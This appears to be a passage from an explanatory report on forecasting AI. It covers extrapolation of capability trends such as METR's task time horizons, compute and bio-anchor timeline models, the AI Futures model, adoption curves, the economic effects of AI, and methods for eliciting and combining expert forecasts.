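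As models improved, the measurements became less precise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, was at about 6 hours two months earlier. Taken literally, the two figures give a doubling time of two months, but the interval also allows for no progress or an elevenfold jump. METR could say only that the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because just five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

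METR added longer tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. The same models still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement and have no checkable answer.

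In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and that the gap is growing. He relies largely on figures from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

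Applying METR's formula to those four numbers, with the tasks treated as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% task time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. So Naam is right about the level, which is almost 20 times lower than on METR's tests. The evidence on growth is weaker. The implied doubling time is five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 but still very short, and an estimate from four numbers could easily be off by a month or two. Naam's comparison, which uses 80% success, shows much slower growth. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a week of real research should start from OpenAI's level, not METR's. With a five-month doubling time, going from 2¼ hours to 40 takes about 21 months.

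### What other people have to keep doing

A fitted line contains no information about why the quantity grew. For each trend, the forecaster has to ask who must keep acting as they have:

| Trend | Recent growth | Whose decisions it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold a year | Chipmakers, investors, power companies, officials |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 4.8-fold in 2025 | Customers and the people who set their budgets |
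| METR's task time horizon | Tenfold a year | Developers who train and release models |

Of the three trends, computing capacity depends on the most actors. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, it would become 39 times as large. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Without more efficient chips, 39 times that capacity would need about 390 gigawatts, or roughly four-fifths of average US electricity use. If chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, it would need about 100 gigawatts. Power companies and local officials would have to approve and build supplies on that scale by 2030.

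The money is at least as hard to find. One large site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. Even if that cost falls by 30% a year, expanding world capacity 39-fold over four years would take almost $9 trillion, nearly half of it in the last year. Large technology companies have so far paid for much of the expansion out of their own income. But capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, the trend also depends on lenders and shareholders.

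The trend is easy to interrupt because very few companies supply AI chips, and Nvidia alone provides over 60% of all AI computing power. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its export rules, according to a report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger. World sales might not fall, because the chips may go to other countries, but a forecast for any of those four countries would have failed immediately.

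A forecaster can include such risks by giving the trend a chance of breaking. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that investors or governments permanently cut annual growth in capacity from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold. The trend then has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of surviving four years, so the median growth over that period is still 39-fold. But there is a 10% chance that growth slows at once and capacity grows only 2.9-fold over the four years, and a 19% chance that it grows 5.5-fold or less. The standard error of the fitted line would never produce such a long lower tail.

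### From compute to dates: biological anchors

Some forecasters go further and use input trends to estimate when AI will reach a given level. The best-known example is the biological anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation is at heart a division:

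Years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

Compute here means effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Its yearly growth is the product of growth in spending, growth in computing power per dollar, and algorithmic progress.

Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and weighted them. One was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The more plausible ones started from the human brain. A model of that size might have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and training it would take about H × 10³⁰ operations, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains. H is the time, in seconds, before the model gets feedback on how well it did. It might be one second for playing a slot machine and years for starting a company. If H is a day, training would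 take about 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, had taken about 10²³, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 10¹².

Cotra's median was in the early 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs with later data that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. The effect shows up in a simplified version of the model with constant growth:

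| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| All corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

One input accounts for nearly all of the difference. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

The 30% figure came mainly from one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers could work directly on such a narrow task, which they couldn't do for transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then matching AlexNet was easy. So the paper's estimate was too low, and Cotra adjusted it in the wrong direction. She had written that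 she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

A sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the answer changes, should have shown that this input needed more work. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as most forecasters now expect. About two years later, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model treated algorithmic progress and the price of computing as fixed numbers instead of ranges. With a range from 30% to 200%, the simplified version gives 13 to 22 years.

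### The same model with different people's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a direct test of sensitivity. In May 2023 Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the compute needed from scaling laws. Hadshar, working with the institute, replaced three of its inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts:

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
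|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Current spending on that run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Every column used the same formula, yet the median moved by 29 years. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Spending growth depends on many actors, and superforecasters were cautious about it. Some noted that training costs had been flat for several years, and others that technology companies were cutting budgets. The tournament's question about algorithmic progress used efficiency gains over AlexNet, the same measure that misled Cotra.

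Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters' inputs had a similar effect on Cotra's model, lowering the chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. But these results differ from what superforecasters themselves believed. With their inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their direct answer was under 4%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, while the model requires only that AI can do a transformative task as well as a person. The rest suggests that superforecasters distrusted the model or had not worked out what their separate forecasts implied together.

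### Feedback from AI to AI research

Cotra's model assumed that people do the research. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, which speeds up progress and lets AI take over more of them. This change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and it moved to 2030 when Crox used Epoch AI's newer figures.

Feedback can shorten a forecast considerably. With Cotra's inputs, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes 1.8 years, so twelve in a row take about 22. If each increase also made further research 10% faster, the second would take 1.6 years, the third 1.5 and the twelfth 0.6, and the total would fall to about 13 years.

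Some direct evidence of feedback now comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which METR reported on in November 2026. An index of benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This evidence covers one company over one year, and the index could overstate progress if developers train for the tests in it.

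### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, combines a capability trend with a feedback model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model extended the trend in METR's task time horizon until it reached a level the forecaster judged sufficient, then simulated how automation would speed up later research.

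In December 2025 the model's central dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色), an article on a Japanese technology site. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, personally expected the automated coder in late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved this to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% task time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

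The effect of these changes can be estimated by assuming a constant doubling time. The 80% figure reached about three hours in April 2026. Going from there to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 11 doublings, which is 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the faster one. Lowering the requirement as well cuts the time to 38 months. The requirement is close to a guess, and the modellers concede that no finite value may be enough.

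In August they added a method that avoids this guess. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

Months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which engineers become dispensable, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The estimate of today's uplift is the weak point. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. Using 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029.

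The three modellers' final forecasts, published in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, differed mainly in the late tail:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

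Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised all of them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the report implies AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the rest, the median date was February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

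This filtering is a valid way to update if the model is sound. But when an observation falls in a model's most extreme 4%, the model may be wrong, and the futures left after filtering are the ones it represents least reliably. METR's figure is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in the model but reach no firm conclusion. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test such models as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

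All the modellers now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The August forecasts were similarly conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can. Whether companies do so depends on many actors. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, and the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 at 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The overall chance of reaching it in 2027 is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 55%.

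## Forecasting adoption and economic effects

Sarma and colleagues point out that even if one company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, wide use and effects on society would come later. Economists call a technology's spread among its potential users diffusion, and they usually forecast it with S-shaped curves.

### The logistic and Bass curves

Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer possible users remain. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic:

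dF/dt = kF(1 − F/L)

F is the share of people using the technology, L is the ceiling that F approaches, and k is the growth rate at the very start. If L is 100%, the logit of F rises in a straight line, by k every year.

The logistic curve assumes that people adopt only because others have. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model with a second reason:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is now the share of eventual users who have already adopted. The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which the rest adopt without copying anyone, perhaps because of an advertisement. The coefficient q measures imitation, so when half of the eventual users have adopted, the others adopt at a yearly rate of p + q/2. If p is zero, the Bass curve is a logistic curve with k equal to q.

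In the Bass model of product adoption, p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence them. Past consumer products typically have a p of about 0.03 and a q of about 0.38. With those values, 4% of eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 6.2.

A forecaster can't learn from either curve how many people will eventually use the technology. As with benchmark scores, early data fit a low ceiling about as well as a high one, because 1 − F/L is close to 1 while adoption so far (F) is small compared with the ceiling (L).

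### LEAP's forecast of assisted work hours

LEAP asked its panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert's answer was 18%. Murphy and colleagues give a baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of an estimated range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

The forecast implies that the logit rises from −3.15 (4.1% of work hours) to −1.52 (18%) in just over six years, or about 0.27 a year. At that rate, it reaches zero, which corresponds to 50% of work hours, in the summer of 2036.

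That date is very sensitive to the forecast for 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less, and a 25% chance that it would be 28% or more. A curve through 9% passes 50% in 2047, and one through 28% passes it in 2033.

The 18% curve passes through 5.4% at the end of 2025. According to Todd, the actual figure was 5.7%, but AI CERTs, a training company, dates that figure to August 2025, when the curve was at 5.0%. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, compared with about 6.0% on the curve. The data have stayed slightly above the curve whichever date is right. But if the 5.7% is from August, growth on the logit scale slowed from 0.46 a year before then to 0.14 a year afterwards. Small survey errors could produce a change that large.

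A larger problem with the baseline is that LEAP showed its respondents a figure of 2%, from an earlier version of the survey paper. Going from 2% to 18% takes a logit rise of 0.39 a year. If the experts were thinking mainly about growth, the same rise from 4.1% would have led them to forecast about 31%. If they were thinking about the level AI would reach, 18% still represents their view.

The wrong baseline also changes how the panel's first forecast should be judged. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's median forecasts as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd correctly counts the 4% as an underestimate, but it was already below the corrected figure for November 2024. The panel also overestimated growth, expecting the share to double in about a year when it actually rose by about two-fifths.

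### Where the ceiling might be

Two curves can pass exactly through 4.1% in November 2024 and 6.3% in May 2026 and still disagree completely about the long run:

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| End of 2030 | 21% | 16% |
| End of 2040 | 85% | 25% |

No survey could detect the difference between the curves in 2025, so the forecaster needs other evidence about the ceiling. One approach is to separate growth in the number of users from growth in how much each one uses AI. The FRED Blog reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in late 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing assisted hours by users suggests that AI assisted about 14.5% of a user's hours at the start of that period and 16% at the end. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore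 came from new users.

If every worker used AI as much as today's users do, it would assist about 16% of work hours, less than the 18% LEAP forecasts for 2030. If 70% of workers used AI, they would have to use it for about a quarter of their hours to reach that forecast. Workers could use AI for many more tasks than they do now. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks have at least half of workers using it.

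Adoption forecasts depend as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of curve. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The share of firms is much lower than the share of the labour force partly because large firms, which employ more people, adopt AI more often. A Gallup poll reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) found that half of employed adults used AI in their work in February 2026, but only 13% did so daily. Depending on the measure, a forecast that "most workers will use AI" could already be true or still be years away.

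Assisted hours may also become a worse measure as AI agents improve, because an agent working alone overnight doesn't assist any employee's hours. The leading laboratories' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, far faster than assisted hours, and autonomous work by agents may explain part of the gap.

### Electric motors and software

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. With Rishi Bommasani, they restated part of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving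 quickly, but they still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

The electrification of factories is a historical example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. The economist Paul David recounted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

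Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. This saved little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, often in new single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power station opened.

Software needs no new buildings, and most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Bick, Blandin and Deming measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. They found that generative AI had spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than either the PC or the internet when they included use at home. An AI subscription also gives a company better models every few months, whereas a motor bought in 1900 stayed the same. New companies can organise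 themselves around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change.

These are good reasons to expect faster adoption, but they apply less to reorganisation, which was the slow part of electrification. A law firm can give everyone a chatbot in a week, but may take years to decide who checks the work, how to charge clients for it and how to train junior lawyers who no longer do routine research.

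The logistic curve allows a rough comparison of adoption speeds. Electric motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in 20 years, a logit rise of about 0.15 a year. The share of work hours assisted by AI has risen twice as fast, by about 0.30 a year. If it slowed to the speed of electric motors, it would reach 12% by the end of 2030 and 50% in about 2044. The evidence so far therefore favours a forecast of adoption faster than electrification but much slower than the growth in what AI can do. However, this evidence covers less than two years, and a share of factory power is very different from a share of work hours.

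### Growth and employment under three levels of capability

Forecasting AI's economic effects requires predicting both how capable AI will be and how it will be used in the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The team came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (generalists chosen for their proven accuracy on short-range questions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took an average of eight hours to complete.

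Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, in scenarios similar to LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. Respondents then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. The economists' average probabilities and median forecasts were:

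| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
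| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The overall forecast of 2.5% growth is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but close to the recent average.

The economists expected that, under rapid progress, machines that surpass people at most tasks would raise growth by only about a percentage point. Even by 2050, they expected growth to be slightly below the 4% a year that the US averaged between 1951 and 1973. AI specialists expected more, forecasting 5.3% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, while the public forecast 4.5% and superforecasters 4.0%. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some economists have discussed. The economists' most common reason for their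 modest forecasts was slow and uneven diffusion, and they often mentioned electrification.

The employment effect is larger. In the rapid scenario, labour force participation falls by 7 percentage points from its February 2026 level of 62%. In the slow scenario it falls by 2.8 points, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. Among about 270 million adults, that is roughly 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which they round to 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would also differ in other ways from one with slow progress.

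### Disagreement about capability and about effects

Karger and colleagues also measured where the spread in the forecasts came from. The variance of the economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030 divides into four parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
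| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and almost all of it is about effects. For participation in 2050, the share from disagreement about effects rises to 39.7%, while the share from disagreement about capability stays at 0.2%.

The earlier table suggests why. If an economist raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion, the expected growth rate rises only from about 2.5% to 2.8%. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress covered a much wider range, from 2.9% to 4.5%. A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in early 2026, is consistent with this. The median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice as high as in the first survey,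 but the median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will be, not about the economics. The findings may differ because Cunningham was trying to explain the gap between economists and people in the industry who expect explosive economic growth, and few of those industry people took part in the survey. The breadth of the rapid scenario could also explain the difference. It covers both AI that barely surpasses people in 2030 and AI that is far ahead of them, so disagreement about capability within that range would count as disagreement about effects.

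Another weakness of the method is that Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate is therefore counted as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little for growth, since the median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. The result is fairly convincing for economists and the range of capabilities they considered, but less convincing as an account of the wider public argument.

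### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become very good at detecting many diseases in scans, but US hospitals still struggle to hire enough radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

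Forecasting that radiologists will lose jobs requires more assumptions than forecasting that software will read scans well. The software has to work on other hospitals' machines and patients, regulators have to approve it, and someone has to accept legal responsibility for its mistakes. Reading scans also has to be most of the job, though radiologists spend much of their time advising other doctors, performing procedures and supervising staff. And the number of scans must not grow enough to use up the time saved.

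An invented example shows how much the last two assumptions matter. Suppose reading images takes 40% of radiologists' time and AI halves it. Each scan then takes 20% less of their time. If the number of scans grows by 3% a year, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before within eight years. If faster results lead doctors to order more scans, hospitals will reach that point sooner.

AI researchers seem to see a similar gap between tasks and jobs. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so part of the 69-year difference must come from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

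### Jobs and productivity in 2026

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In 2025, they estimated a 13% relative decline. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so other factors may explain part of the decline.

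Such a change could easily be too small to notice in national figures. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment lowers total employment by only about 0.4%. Labour force participation fell by 0.6 percentage points between January 2025 and February 2026, faster than the economists' forecast of 61% in 2030 implied, but ageing and lower immigration could explain that. Todd, who expected no large effects on jobs or GDP by now, says there have been none. The writer Hanania accepts that predictions of rapid AI progress have been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him.

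Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of its range over the past two years. In Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of work hours that workers reported saving rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If all of that additional time had gone into extra output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth. But the figures depend on workers guessing how long their work would have taken without AI, and some may have used the saved time for breaks instead of more work.

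The reported time savings are already larger than some long-range forecasts of AI's total economic effect. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) bases its adoption timeline on how comparable technologies spread, and projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Either much of the time saved does not become output, or the projection is too low.

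A forecaster can use the same figures to estimate how adoption affects productivity. AI assists 6.3% of work hours, and workers report saving 2.2% of hours, about 35% as many. If that ratio holds and all the saved time becomes output, LEAP's forecast of 18% would add about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth until the end of 2030, and the economists' forecast of 10.1% would add about 0.3. Karger and colleagues put the boost from the IT boom of the late 1990s at about 0.65 points a year, on a related measure. Economists would probably notice an effect of 0.9 points before 2030, but they could easily mistake 0.3 for ordinary variation.

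## Eliciting and combining expert judgement

Nobody can fit a curve to how companies will reorganise around AI in the 2040s, so Karger and colleagues asked economists for their judgement. An organiser who wants a panel's probability for the licensing law, or for anything else with little data behind it, can follow six steps:

1. Choose a panel whose members know different things.
2. Brief them on the resolution criteria, the relevant base rates and recent events.
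3. Collect each member's estimate in private, with reasons.
4. Show everyone the estimates and the reasons.
5. Let members revise, again in private.
6. Combine the revised estimates into one.

### Choosing and briefing the panel

A large panel is less useful than it looks if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone's errors are typically the same size and that ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging n members is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

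n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between panel members' errors (ρ) is 0.5, ten members provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide only as much as 2.0. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred provide as much as about nine. AI researchers who read the same papers and follow the same METR chart probably have highly correlated errors. For the licensing law, five people who between them know Congress, lobbying, drug regulation, AI and forecasting might well do better than a hundred from one of those fields. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) lists a survey in which people with different kinds of expertise gave significantly different dates for human-level AI.

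A bad briefing also gives everyone the same error, as when LEAP showed its panel an outdated figure for assisted work hours. The format of the answer can also change the estimate. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. When people had to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. An organiser can catch some of these format effects by asking for the same probability in both forms and querying any answers that don't match.

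### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weights

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Panellists answer in writing and never learn who said what. A coordinator circulates the range of answers and the reasons for the unusual ones, and everyone answers again, often two or three times. Anonymity helps when rank could distort the answers, since a junior researcher may not want to contradict her chief executive in a meeting. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. The danger is that panellists move towards the middle only because it is the middle, which increases agreement even if nobody has learned anything new.

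The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets panellists talk to each other. Each first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator before making a second private estimate, and they don't have to agree. Discussion is especially good at exposing misread questions, such as LEAP's question about what share of its panel would choose "rapid" progress. Discussing the licensing question would soon reveal that one member was counting executive orders.

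Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If she is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those shares at least as badly by chance. Cooke multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges:

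Weight = calibration × information

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, one true answer falls below her range, one above it, and four on each side of her median within the range, so her calibration score is 0.83. For the second, three true answers fall below his range, three above it, and two on each side of his median within the range, so his calibration score is 0.002. Even if his information score is twice hers, he gets less than 1% of the weight.

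Only Cooke's method weights experts by evidence of their skill, and anyone can check the weights afterwards. But the test questions must require the same skill as the real question. Questions from 2025 about benchmark scores and revenue now have answers, but someone who did well on those may be bad at predicting what Congress will do. For the licensing law, the IDEA protocol seems the best choice, because the most likely problems are that someone misreads the question and that one member knows something the others don't.

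### Combining five probabilities

The simplest ways to combine probabilities are the mean and the median. A third way is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Combined probability = O / (1 + O)

This is the same as averaging the logits and converting back. Here are three invented panels on the licensing law:

| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
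|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% | 15% | 15% | 14.6% |
| 2%, 8%, 15%, 25%, 70% | 24% | 15% | 15.9% |
| 0.1%, 8%, 15%, 25%, 70% | 23.6% | 15% | 9.4% |

The choice of average hardly matters for the first panel, but it matters when people disagree widely, especially when someone is close to 0% or 100%. In the third panel, one sceptic has gone from 2% to 0.1%, which barely changes the mean but cuts the geometric figure by two-fifths. A single answer of 0% would have reduced it to zero. This sensitivity is a serious drawback on long-range questions, because it takes a very large number of cases to check whether a forecaster who says 0.1% is better than one who says 2%.

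The mean makes sense if one panellist probably understands the situation correctly and the organiser can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are making noisy estimates from similar evidence. The median protects against a careless or dishonest answer, but it would also ignore a panellist who said 70% because she had counted the votes. The organiser should read her reasons before using any of the formulas.

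Some organisers then move the result further from 50%, reasoning that people with different evidence would be more confident if they could see all of it. Multiplying the logit by 1.5, for example, turns 15.9% into about 8%. This is risky for AI forecasts because most panellists have seen much the same evidence.

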